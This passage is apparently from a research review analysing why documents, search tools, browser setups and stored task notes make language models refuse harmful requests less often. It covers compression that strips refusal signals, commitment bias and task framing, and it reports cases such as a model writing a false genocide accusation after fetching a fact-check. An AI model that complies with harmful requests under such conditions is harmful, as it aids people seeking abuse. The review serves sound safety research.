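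Training on factual questions alone made the agent more harmful, which suggests that practice at answering from documents can weaken refusal if none of the practice requests are harmful. The safety training then almost eliminated harmful responses, but the agent also largely stopped searching when given harmful instructions, and it responded to about 95% of them without any documents. So the result does not show whether the agent would refuse a harmful question that already came with documents.

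Searching less was probably not the only improvement. When Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe queries in the agent trained on factual questions, its rate of harmful responses fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe documents from the search results instead lowered it to 35.2%.

The same model supplied the training rewards and judged the final test, so the agent may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the safety-trained agent's rate was 5.9% instead of 0.2%, still far below the 40.6% for the agent trained only on factual questions.

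### The price of extra safety training

Zhan and colleagues kept wrongful refusals to 12.1% by rewarding useful responses, but other methods led to more. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* also tested two methods of additional safety training on a small reasoning model. Both versions of the model responded safely to every harmful request stated outright, but still gave unsafe responses when they had to infer the harmful aim. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other.

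*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes these wrongful refusals to cues in the wording of the training prompts. Safety training links refusal to these cues, and some of them are harmless, so the model also refuses harmless requests that contain the harmless ones.

In Meta's tests on English prompts, checking both inputs and outputs with the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 reduced violations by 86% but roughly doubled the rate of false refusals. If a training experiment reports only a drop in harmful responses, the model may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

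### Helpfulness learned on short prompts carries over

The strongest objection to the length-mismatch explanation is that other kinds of fine-tuning work well on long prompts even when the training examples are short. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes ProLong, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers continued pretraining on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, then fine-tuned it on conversations averaging 1,200 tokens. On tests with 128,000 tokens, ProLong had the best average score among the models of about 10 billion parameters compared.

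Adding long examples to the fine-tuning lowered ProLong's average score on long tasks from 55.7 to 54.1 when they made up 1% of the tokens, and to 43.3 when they made up half. The score on questions about retrieved passages also fell, from 58.1 to 48.8, even though the long examples included such questions. The developers had generated these examples automatically, so poor quality may be part of the reason.

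The Qwen team later found similar transfer in preference training. Training on samples of at most 8,192 tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B-1M's score on a test of long conversations from 7.32 to 8.08, and two related models also improved. Supervised fine-tuning for these models had already included long examples, which may have made the transfer easier. Neither project measured refusal in these tests.

### Why refusal might carry over less well

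Pretraining may partly explain why models can still use the documents in a long prompt but refuse less often. Ordinary text contains many long documents followed by summaries, answers and discussion, so the model already knows how to use documents, and fine-tuning on short conversations only has to bring out that ability. But ordinary text rarely has several pages of encyclopedia articles followed by a question and a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal direction has little precursor in the pretrained model fits this explanation, though it comes from a single model family.

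Refusal may also depend on superficial cues, as Kim and Kim's results suggested, and one such cue could be that the prompt looks like a short, direct question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* does not test whether removing a harmless cue from a harmful prompt prevents a refusal.

The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people judge helpfulness and refusal by different standards. Llama-3-8B responded safely to 99.7% of An and colleagues' questions without documents and 92.1% with harmless paragraphs in the prompt. A similar drop in a helpfulness score would still count as successful transfer, but here it means about 26 times as many unsafe responses.

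Refusal can also transfer very well to long prompts, since most models still responded safely to explicit harmful requests within 64,000 tokens of book text. So if refusal weakens in ordinary RAG prompts because they differ from the prompts used in safety training, the cause is more likely to be the documents or the instruction to use them than the length.

### When meaning survives but refusal does not

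The compression experiment by Nguyen and Lin is the clearest case of refusal failing while the meaning of a request survives. The encoders that turned each request into vectors were originally trained to preserve content, and that training did not reward preserving whatever triggers refusal. The chat model had learned to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary tokens.

| Model | Refused harmful requests | Refused them after compression |
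|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 9.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate also fell on two public test sets, from 84.0% to 47.5% on one and from 93.5% to 70.2% on the other.

Nguyen and Lin then looked for the refusal signal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B v0.2. They trained a linear classifier on the activations for uncompressed prompts and applied it to the compressed ones. The signal was strongly positive for harmful requests in ordinary text, but after compression it was negative and close to its level for requests the models answer.

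This collapse does not fully explain the behaviour. Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused 85.9% of the harmful requests after compression, even though its measured signal had collapsed. Either refusal can happen without that signal, or the classifier measures it poorly in compressed prompts because it was trained only on ordinary ones.

An intervention gives better evidence that the models could still refuse, although compressed requests apparently no longer triggered refusals. Nguyen and Lin added a refusal-related direction to the compressed vectors, most strongly where a classifier detected harmful intent. This brought refusals back to nearly their original level without retraining the chat model.

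This experiment has only a loose connection to RAG. Nguyen and Lin compressed the request itself and added no documents, whereas compression software usually compresses the documents and leaves the user's question in ordinary words. Vectors also differ far more from a chat model's usual input than a few paragraphs of Wikipedia do. The experiment shows that refusal can depend on the form of a request as well as its meaning, but not whether ordinary documents change the form enough to affect refusal.

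### A mismatch can explain too much

Every prompt differs from the training prompts in some way, so when a model fails to refuse, people can always find a difference afterwards and call it the cause. When the model refuses, they can say the training covered the prompt well enough. No result could disprove an explanation used this way, and developers' secrecy about their training data makes it harder to check.

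The mismatch explanation also overlaps with the other proposed causes. Along with a mismatch, An and colleagues suggest that the model puts helpfulness ahead of safety and that relevant documents make a subject seem harmless. Either could happen because the model's training lacked prompts with documents. Attention dilution could also reflect a mismatch if training on long prompts would have taught the model to attend more strongly to the request.

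If further training fixes the problem, we still can't tell what caused it. Suppose developers train a model to refuse harmful questions that come with documents, and the unsafe-response rate falls. The training may have made the model more likely to start with an apology, increased its attention to the question, or made it more cautious about everything. Recovery training also makes models safer by adding a kind of example that was missing, but its designers chose those examples to fix refusals that depend too much on the first few words of the response.

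Researchers could still test the three gaps by varying them one at a time in training. They could make three versions of the same set of harmful questions and refusals: one with long harmless text in the user's message, one with short documents that the instruction doesn't mention, and one with an instruction to answer from sources. Each version would need matching harmless questions with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every prompt in the new format. If the problem is a mismatch in length, the first version should help most on long prompts and do little for a question with one short document. If all three versions improved safety equally on every kind of prompt, including plain questions, the benefit would come from additional safety training in general.

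## Does the job of answering from documents displace the judgement of harm?

Documents in a RAG prompt usually come with an instruction, such as to summarise a page or answer only from the sources. According to the task framing explanation, fine-tuning has taught models to complete such tasks, so a model given one processes a harmful question as more text without assessing whether to help. An and colleagues suggest a version of this idea, in which instructions to combine sources fall outside safety training.

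### A changed reading or a conflict between instructions

Suppose a user asks a RAG system how to forge a cheque, and the prompt includes an instruction to answer from five encyclopedia paragraphs. Because of that instruction, the model might treat the question as a request to report what the paragraphs contain about cheques rather than a request for help with fraud. If so, the harm signal in its activations should be weaker than usual, and the model should be less likely to call the request harmful when asked.

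Alternatively, the model may process the question as it would without documents, while the instruction to answer competes with its training to refuse. In that case, the harm signal should stay strong and only the refusal signal should fall. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measured the two signals separately, but no one appears to have applied its method to RAG prompts.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the instruction changes how the model reads the user's question, having the model judge that question before it sees the task should help. If two instructions conflict, the developer has to make clear which one takes priority.

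Yu and colleagues propose both mechanisms and test neither. They call the changed reading a "task framing shift" and the conflict "instructional interference".

### Five models with search tools

Yu and colleagues compared how often five models refused harmful requests when answering directly, when working as agents that could search Wikipedia, and when working as agents that could search the web. The requests were the unsafe prompts in XSTest and the harmful web tasks in SafeArena. The table gives the refusal rates.

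| Model | XSTest, no search | XSTest, Wikipedia | XSTest, web | SafeArena, no search | SafeArena, Wikipedia | SafeArena, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 90% | 62% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 82% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 88% | 63% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95% | 81% | 79% | 86% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 75% | 68% | 57% |

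Every model refused less often with search. Most of the differences in refusal rates between Wikipedia and web search are within the margin of error, so searching the open web does not seem much worse than searching Wikipedia. A second web agent, built with different software, also refused less often than the plain models.

Refusals sometimes fell sharply with only a small loss of safety. An automated judge scored the safety of each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. With Wikipedia text in the prompt, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 12 percentage points, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81. Llama must therefore have given harmless answers to some of the prompts it had previously refused. Qwen's score fell further, from 4.91 to 4.27.

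Yu and colleagues also compared the agents with "uncensored" models, versions of the open models with the refusal direction removed. They conclude that search can lower refusals to uncensored levels. For some models, that level still includes many refusals, because the removal did not always work well. Without search, the uncensored Llama still refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, while the uncensored Qwen refused 6%.

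Refusal rates fell less in larger models. In tests of four sizes of Gemma 3, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate on XSTest from 99% to 68% in the 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 100% to 94% in the 27-billion-parameter one. On SafeArena, the rate fell by 58 points in the smallest model and 21 in the largest. Yu and colleagues rightly stress that refusals fell at every size, but these results also suggest that a more capable model is better at doing the task and judging the request at the same time.

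### One document or one new job?

Yu and colleagues then varied how much the Llama agent retrieved. One version ran a single search and read one document, while another searched up to four times and took ten documents each time. Most of the loss of refusal was already present with one document, and the extra searches added little. When they improved the search queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 16.8% to 49.7%. This did not make the agent less safe, and safety was often slightly better than before.

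Task framing predicts this pattern, because the instruction is the same whether the agent reads one document or forty. But the agent with one document also has a search tool and instructions for using it, which the plain model lacks. Yu and colleagues did not test an agent that had the tool and the instructions but retrieved nothing, so the instructions alone could have caused most of the loss in safety. The experiment therefore does not establish their conclusion that the mere presence of retrieved text makes a model less safe.

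The software around the model may matter. Yu and colleagues built another Llama agent that also searched Wikipedia, but it matched passages by meaning and ran on different software. It refused 68% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 86% for the original Wikipedia agent, and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 65%. The two agents probably read different passages, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference.

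### The same material under different tasks

A better test changes the task and keeps the text fixed. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* and found that models would summarise harmful documents that they often refused to translate.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether seven open models would fetch a web page when given its address and a tool for fetching it. The models had not yet seen the page, so its text could not influence their decision. They fetched it 95% to 100% of the time when asked to summarise it, but 8% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, when asked to use the same page for something harmful.

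They then split 147 of the harmful requests into a subject, an operation (what the user wants done) and a modifier asking for detail. They made eight versions of each request by neutralising or removing the parts in every combination, and measured the effect of each part as the average difference between the four pairs of versions that differ only in that part. Replacing a harmful operation with a neutral one made the models fetch the page 19 percentage points more often on average. The effect was 8 points for the subject and 7 for the modifier. The operation had the largest effect in six of the seven open models and in all three commercial models tested.

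So models react more to what they are asked to do than to the subject, as task framing requires. This is not enough to establish task framing, because a request with a neutral operation really is less harmful, and a model with perfect judgement would also fetch the page more often. In a RAG prompt, the user still asks for a harmful operation, but the developer's instruction puts that request inside a harmless task. Task framing can explain the drop in refusals only if the model gives more weight to the harmless task than to the harmful request inside it, and Nawal and colleagues did not test requests nested in this way.

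Models represent the kind of task prominently in their activations. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared activations for twelve kinds of task, including answering a question from supplied text, and found that each kind formed its own cluster. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused stayed in their task's cluster instead of moving towards the harmful requests that it refused. A refusal threshold learned in one cluster might therefore work poorly in another, but the finding about wrongful refusals does not show this.

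### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests, each with one version for ordinary chat and matched versions for a model with software tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools and there was no added pressure.

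The activations partly explain the difference. In four of the five models, activation along the refusal direction was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activation predicted an unsafe call. Gupta and colleagues then restored the activation to its level in the chat version. In four models this prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model made no call. In Gemma-3-27B it prevented 90%, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls before the change.

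If tools weakened refusal only by lowering this one signal, restoring it should have prevented most of the unsafe calls. But the measurement is imperfect. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often, whereas removing a refusal direction should make them refuse less often. The direction may also reflect recognition of harm rather than refusal, so the result does not distinguish a changed reading from a conflict. The tool versions also told the model which tools to use, so the wording changed along with the tools.

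### What makes browser agents more compliant?

Browser agents are an extreme case of giving a model a job. The model reads a web page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, then repeats this with the result. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 100 harmful browser tasks, each paired with a chat version that differed as little as possible. GPT-4o went along with 12% of the chat requests and 74% of the browser tasks. Rates for the other browser agents ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-405B to 67% for GPT-4-turbo.

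Kumar and colleagues also gave the models tools without the rest of the browser setup, and the models were about as safe as in chat. Putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request made little difference either, except in Gemini 1.5, which became less safe. The page came with no task, so task framing predicts that the models would keep refusing, as most did. But the same page preceded all 100 requests, so it was off-topic for nearly all of them, and a page on the subject of the request might have had more effect.

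A browser agent also gets many chances to comply, while a RAG system that gives one answer gets only one. Kumar and colleagues saw agents refuse several times and then carry on with the task. Their attack tests allowed up to ten steps. If a model had an independent 5% chance of complying at each step, the chance that it would comply at least once in ten steps would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real steps are not independent, but part of the gap between chat and browser agents could arise this way, even if the model reads the request the same way in both settings.

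In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added the parts of a browser agent to GPT-4o one at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times each.

| Setup | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 100% |
| Request also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| The same, plus instructions to choose actions step by step | 73.3% |
| The same, plus web pages and a history of past actions | 53.3% |

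The system prompt normally holds the developer's standing instructions. When the harmful request appeared only in the user's message, GPT-4o refused every time, with or without the instructions about browser actions. The job mattered only when the request also appeared in the system prompt. This is a problem for the simplest form of task framing, in which giving the model a job is enough to reduce refusals. A conflict between instructions fits the result better, because text in the system prompt may carry more authority. So does a training mismatch, which Chiang and colleagues suggest, since safety training would rarely put a harmful request there.

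The experiment is very small. A fall of 20 percentage points is six of 30 responses, and three runs of the same request are not independent evidence. The last step also added page text, length and a record of earlier actions at once.

Agents often rephrase the user's request before acting on it. When Chiang and colleagues turned this off, clear refusals rose by 13.3 points. They suggest that rephrasing can make a harmful request sound milder, which would change what the model reads. Some RAG systems also rewrite questions before searching, but the model usually still sees the original question.

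### Records of harmless work

Some agents store notes on completed tasks and retrieve them for later ones. These notes resemble retrieved documents, except that they describe how to do a task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less safe on browser tasks and simulated household tasks.

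Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the added length was responsible by removing the notes and lengthening the agent's standing instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that each agent went along with.

| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
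| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains almost none of the rise on these tasks, and the results on the household tasks were similar. Retrieving more notes at once made a GPT-4o agent less safe, even though each note was harmless.

The notes could have this effect by encouraging the agent to act or by making it better at acting. Zhao and colleagues sorted the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one by main cause. In most, the agent had followed a procedure from the notes, either a general one or one that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting. In others, the agent had previously failed for technical reasons rather than refused, and the notes had only taught it the output format it needed to finish the task. These made up at most 17% of the browser cases but up to 39% of the household ones.

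This is good evidence that the content of harmless text can reduce refusal, but it is weaker evidence about encyclopedia paragraphs, which state facts and contain no examples of finishing a job. In the closest parallel, training on factual questions alone made Zhan and colleagues' search agent more harmful. Researchers could test whether the examples of completed work are responsible by replacing the notes with factual passages of the same length on the same subjects.

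Zhao and colleagues also tried adding notes in which the agent had refused harmful tasks. These largely prevented the loss of safety, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Safety instructions as a remedy

If the agent's instructions weaken refusal, other instructions might restore it. Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer before giving it. Averaged over the five models, this recovered 31% to 64% of the refusals lost on the two sets of harmful requests, depending on the agent. With Wikipedia, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 86% to 97%, almost its original level, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 85% to 76%.

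These instructions were mild because they let the agent reword a troubling search query in more neutral terms and continue, and revise a bad answer instead of withholding it. An instruction simply to refuse harmful requests might have restored more refusals.

Nawal and colleagues tested a safety warning in the system prompt, a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, and both together. On average, these reduced the rate at which models fetched pages for harmful requests by 14.2 points. With both in place, the models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

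Gupta and colleagues tested a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged the use of tools. The table shows how often a request refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Neutral | Stressing safety | Encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 25% | 23% | 49% |
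| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Stressing safety helped every model, though Mistral hardly changed. Encouraging tool use made Mistral and Command R much less safe, but the other three became slightly safer. If the task and safety simply competed to determine whether a model refused, encouraging tool use should have weakened refusal in all five. But the user's messages already told the models which tools to use, so the encouragement may have added little. The columns also cover somewhat different requests, because the system prompt affected which requests a model refused in chat.

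Safety instructions partly worked, which shows that many of these models can still recognise the harm when prompted to look for it, but not why they failed to act on it before. The instructions could correct a change in how the model reads the request, give safety more weight against the task of answering from the documents, or make the model more cautious about everything. The results of these three experiments don't include how many more harmless requests the models refused because of the added instructions.

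### How far task framing can explain the effect of documents

Task framing explains the effect of a single document more easily than attention dilution does, because the instruction to answer from documents is added with the first document. But task framing cannot explain why the unsafe-response rates An and colleagues reported tended to rise further with more paragraphs, since the instruction stayed the same.

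The RAG-Safety-Bench results are harder to explain by the instruction to answer from documents alone. If that instruction were enough to displace the judgement of harm, both on-topic and off-topic articles should have made all five models less safe, but they did not. Nawal and colleagues likewise found in an earlier experiment that safety returned to its baseline with off-topic pages.

Task framing could still explain the results if some of the safe responses to off-topic documents were refusals only because the documents lacked the information needed to answer. The instruction to answer from the documents would then weaken refusal only when they contain information the model can use. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation depend on the subject of the documents as well as the instruction.

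## Why do documents on the same subject matter more than unrelated ones?

*Relevance as a Vulnerability*, by Nawal and colleagues, has the most detailed test of how a document's subject affects refusals. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and searched the web for pages related to each one. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request, and from 1 to 5 for stance, where 1 means the page opposes what the request asks for and 5 means it supplies it in full. They kept only pages that scored at least 3 for relevance. They aimed for one page at each stance level for each request and ended up with 1,405 pages.

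Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then responded to the requests. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On a sample of 400 responses, GPT-4o agreed with a human scorer (a kappa of 0.74) almost as closely as two humans agreed with each other (0.79).

### One page supplied in different ways

| How the model received the page | Mean harmfulness score |
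|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page placed in the prompt, before the request | 2.47 |
| Model fetches the page after reading the request | 2.66 |
| Model fetches the page in an earlier turn, before reading the request | 2.44 |

More than three quarters of the largest rise was present when the page was simply in the prompt. These are averages, and the models differed widely. When the model fetched the page after reading the request, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 3.45, but Phi-4-mini's rose only from 1.17 to 1.67. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.05 is hard to interpret because 47% of its outputs were further tool calls instead of answers, and GPT-4o scored those too.

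### Does having begun the task make refusal less likely?

The last two rows of the table show conditions with the same tool and pages. In the first, the user asks the model, in one message, to fetch a page and use it for something harmful. In the other, the user asks only for the page, and makes the harmful request after the page has arrived. Scores were higher with the single message in seven of the eight models, by 0.22 points on average. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias. They infer that once a model has acted on a harmful request by fetching a page for it, the model is less likely to refuse.

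Tests of other explanations used six of the models and the pages that contain everything the user requested. In these tests, splitting the conversation into two turns lowered the score by 0.29.

- **An extra chance to refuse.** Adding a harmless exchange before the single message lowered the score by only 0.10, so an extra turn explains about a third of the difference.
- **Fading influence.** An unrelated question between the fetch and the request lowered the score by a further 0.11, but a second one lowered it by only 0.02. If the page lost influence steadily with distance, the second question should have had a similar effect to the first.
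- **Formatting.** In a separate test on nine models, they put the page in the prompt and formatted it as tool output, without a real fetch. A real fetch gave higher scores in eight of the nine, though the difference in Llama was negligible.

The order of the text could also explain the gap. In the single-message condition, the page arrives after the request, so the model reads it last before answering. When the page is in the prompt or comes from an earlier turn, the request is last, and those two conditions have almost the same mean score. No control puts the page after the request without a fetch, so the effect of having begun the task remains uncertain.

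An agent can comply at the first step of a task and still refuse partway through. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, refusal rates were markedly higher over a whole task than at the first step, although several open agents never refused at all. Hadeliya and colleagues also saw agents refuse after a few tool calls. They suggest that a search can look harmless when the action that follows it does not.

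Seeing a tool can make a model refuse less, even before the model uses it. Rodríguez and colleagues showed eight models the relevant tools but told them to reply in words. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 39.5%, and the other seven models also refused less. A prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had no consistent effect. The presence of a tool may therefore explain part of the difference in refusal rates between a page placed in the prompt and a fetched page. It cannot explain the difference between the two fetching conditions, because both included the tool.

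### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal and colleagues then compared pages with different stances, always having the model fetch the page after reading the request.

| Page | Mean harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| 1: opposes the request, for example with warnings | 2.25 |
| 2: discusses the subject without supplying what is asked | 2.73 |
| 3: supplies part of it | 2.71 |
| 4: supplies most of it | 2.71 |
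| 5: supplies all of it | 2.91 |

Pages at the top of the scale contain the answer, so pages at the first two levels are the closest to harmless documents. Even pages that argue against the behaviour raised the score in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five. Pages that only discuss the subject raised it as much as pages that supply most of the answer. Nawal and colleagues acknowledge that the pages at each level also differ in length, authority and wording, so stance may not be the only reason the scores differ.

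The results agree with RAG-Safety-Bench more closely for individual models than on average. Three models appear in both studies. With pages opposing the request, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed no reliable change. RAG-Safety-Bench likewise found that on-topic articles without the answer made Qwen clearly less safe, but not Llama or Gemma. Both studies suggest that the effect of on-topic text depends heavily on the model.

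### The same instruction with an unrelated page

To test the effect of the subject, Nawal and colleagues kept the harmful request and the instruction to answer from the page, but replaced the page with one on a different subject. The mean score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 with no page. A replication gave 1.80.

If length or the instruction were enough to weaken refusal, the score should have stayed high. Shortening the on-topic pages also lowered the score less than would be expected if length were the cause. When six of the models received 400-word summaries of the pages, their scores were 0.58 above the level with no page, compared with 0.92 for the full pages. Scores were 0.88 above the no-page level when the models received the five passages of each page that best matched the request in a keyword search, which is close to an ordinary RAG prompt.

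Every on-topic condition told the model to base its answer on the page, so the effect may depend on both the shared subject and that instruction.

The unrelated pages were also a poor substitute for harmless documents. They came from a pool of 15 pages about malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a Linux security flaw. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* found that harmful passages can make a model refuse more, so these pages may have lowered the scores where harmless pages would not. Some of the low scores may also be due to the model refusing because it lacked information, since a page about cash machines doesn't help with most other requests.

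Another control avoids both problems. Six models fetched the Wikipedia article on bicycles and then received the harmful request, with no instruction to use the article. The article was harmless, and the models had no reason to decline on the grounds that it lacked the answer. Their mean score was about 1.74, close to the 1.80 that the same models average with no page. This is good evidence that fetching a harmless, unrelated document does not by itself weaken refusal. But the control used an unrelated page and also dropped the instruction, so it can't show which of the two changes matters. Testing an on-topic page with no instruction to use it would help separate them.

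### Why better retrieval made no difference

Yu and colleagues found that their agent became no less safe when they improved its search. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that relevance matters, because they did not measure how closely the pages retrieved for harmful requests matched those requests. They measured the improvement on HoVer, a set of factual claims to be checked against Wikipedia, by the share of the articles needed to check a claim that appeared among the top five results.

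Even a poorly tuned search for a request about poisons will probably return pages about poisons, though it may miss the exact article the agent needs. If so, every version of Yu and colleagues' agent read mostly on-topic pages, and their experiment varied the precision of the search but hardly changed the subject of the text. Nawal and colleagues changed the subject directly. The two results are compatible, but Yu and colleagues' evidence does not support their broader conclusion that the loss of safety is largely independent of the retrieved context.

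### Smaller effects in closed models

Nawal and colleagues repeated two of the comparisons on closed commercial models and DeepSeek-V3, using only pages that oppose the request. The first column of figures shows how much the score changed when such a page was added. The second shows the difference in score between fetching the page after the request and fetching it in an earlier turn. A positive figure in the second column fits commitment bias.

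| Model | Effect of the page | Effect of fetching after the request |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 for the page, 3.7 for the fetch) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |

The average effect of such a page in the open models was +0.45. Only the two Gemini models came near or above that, and the effect was tiny in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude. DeepSeek-V3 became more harmful when it fetched the page first, with 32.7% of its responses scoring 3 or more, compared with 23.1% when it fetched the page after reading the request. Nobody has explained this reversal, and it counts against treating commitment bias as a general property of language models.

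The first column also leaves out requests for copyrighted text, where the page lowered the score by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models. Nawal and colleagues argue that these pages are not really on-topic because they discuss copyright enforcement instead of the requested work. Their reasoning is reasonable, but including these requests would make the page look much less harmful in those four models.

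In all the main comparisons, the page's address came with the request, so the results don't show how often a system would find such pages by itself. When given a fetching tool and left to decide whether to use it, o4-mini used it on 1.4% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5-3B on 85.1%.

### Masking the subject words

Nawal and colleagues also measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were to start a response with a token that typically begins a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". They used requests for which a page opposing the behaviour had raised the harmfulness score. In one condition, GPT-4o rewrote the page, replacing words specific to the harmful subject with neutral placeholders and keeping the warnings.

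| Page | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Page opposing the request | 18% | 30% |
| The same page with subject words masked | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

These figures provide a measurement needed to support the shallow alignment explanation. At least in these two models, on-topic text shifts the response away from a refusal at the first token. The warnings alone do not cause the shift, because they remained when the subject words were removed.

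The return of refusal openings is harder to interpret. "Unfortunately" can also begin a refusal for lack of information, and a page full of placeholders contains little information. Nawal and colleagues also chose requests where the original page had weakened refusal. If that effect depended on the page's exact wording, almost any rewrite might have restored refusal. The summary experiment makes this less likely, since GPT-4o's summaries kept the subject and most of the rise in harmfulness, but it used a different measure.

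### Where the harmful details come from

Nawal and colleagues propose that these results come from topical activation, in which a page about a subject makes related words and facts more probable, including harmful ones the model learned in pretraining. On this account, even a safety notice could bring harmful information into the answer.

To find out where the harmful details came from, the researchers sampled 100 requests for each of the two Qwen models and studied the cases where a page opposing the request had raised the score. GPT-4o scored the pages as if they were responses. The pages averaged 2.35 for the smaller model and 1.93 for the larger one, while the models' actual responses averaged 4.15 and 4.29, so the responses were far more harmful than the pages they were supposed to draw on.

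They also compared the responses with text the same models wrote with refusal disabled and no page in the prompt. Of the responses suitable for this comparison, 11 of 14 from the smaller model and 10 of 11 from the larger one shared more of their vocabulary with this text than with the page. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two answers to the same request tend to resemble each other more than either resembles a web article, wherever their content came from.

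In one example from Nawal and colleagues, it is hard to tell whether the harmful content came from the model or from the document it retrieved. Llama-3.1-8B refused to add a false accusation of genocide to an encyclopedia article. After fetching a fact-check that refuted the accusation, it wrote the passage and added citations that were not on the page. The researchers attribute the harmful content to the model's own knowledge. But the passage repeats an allegation about water supplies that the fact-check describes and refutes, so part of the content probably came from the page.

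Responses were more harmful when the model knew more, as expected if stored knowledge is the source of the harmful content. When the prompt included a page opposing the request, the larger Qwen model's mean harmfulness score was 4.15 for requests it could answer harmfully with refusal disabled and 2.25 for the rest. The relationship held after adjusting for the score without a page. The smaller model's scores were 3.73 and 2.40, but the relationship was weak after the same adjustment.

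One result suggests the opposite. In the smaller model, the page raised the score for 15.6% of the requests that the model could answer and 34.5% of those it could not. Nawal and colleagues argue that the requests the model could answer already had high scores without a page, so they had less room to rise.

The counts in this part of the paper are also inconsistent. Those percentages imply about seven cases among the requests the smaller model could answer, but the vocabulary comparison uses 14. The masking experiment uses 50 cases per model, but Nawal and colleagues had counted only 26 and 28 in the same samples. The broad pattern may well hold once the counts are corrected, but the exact figures need checking.

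### Does the page make the request look legitimate?

A rival explanation is that a relevant document changes what the model infers about the user's purpose. Someone who asks about bomb threats and supplies an emergency plan could be a building manager preparing a drill, so the model may treat the request as less harmful and answer it. An and colleagues similarly suggested that relevant documents make a subject seem harmless.

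Both explanations fit the finding that harmful details come from the model, so this finding does not show why the model failed to refuse. A model that treats a request as legitimate will also answer from its own knowledge, and greater knowledge will make the answer more harmful.

Topical activation doesn't fully explain why documents on the same subject matter more. The harmful request already names its subject, yet the model usually refuses when it receives the request alone. More text on the subject would have to make an answer more likely without making a refusal more likely by the same amount. It isn't obvious that this happens, since the same text could also make the model more likely to detect the danger. In Chen and colleagues' tests, guardrails recognised unsafe text slightly better when the surrounding text was on the same subject.

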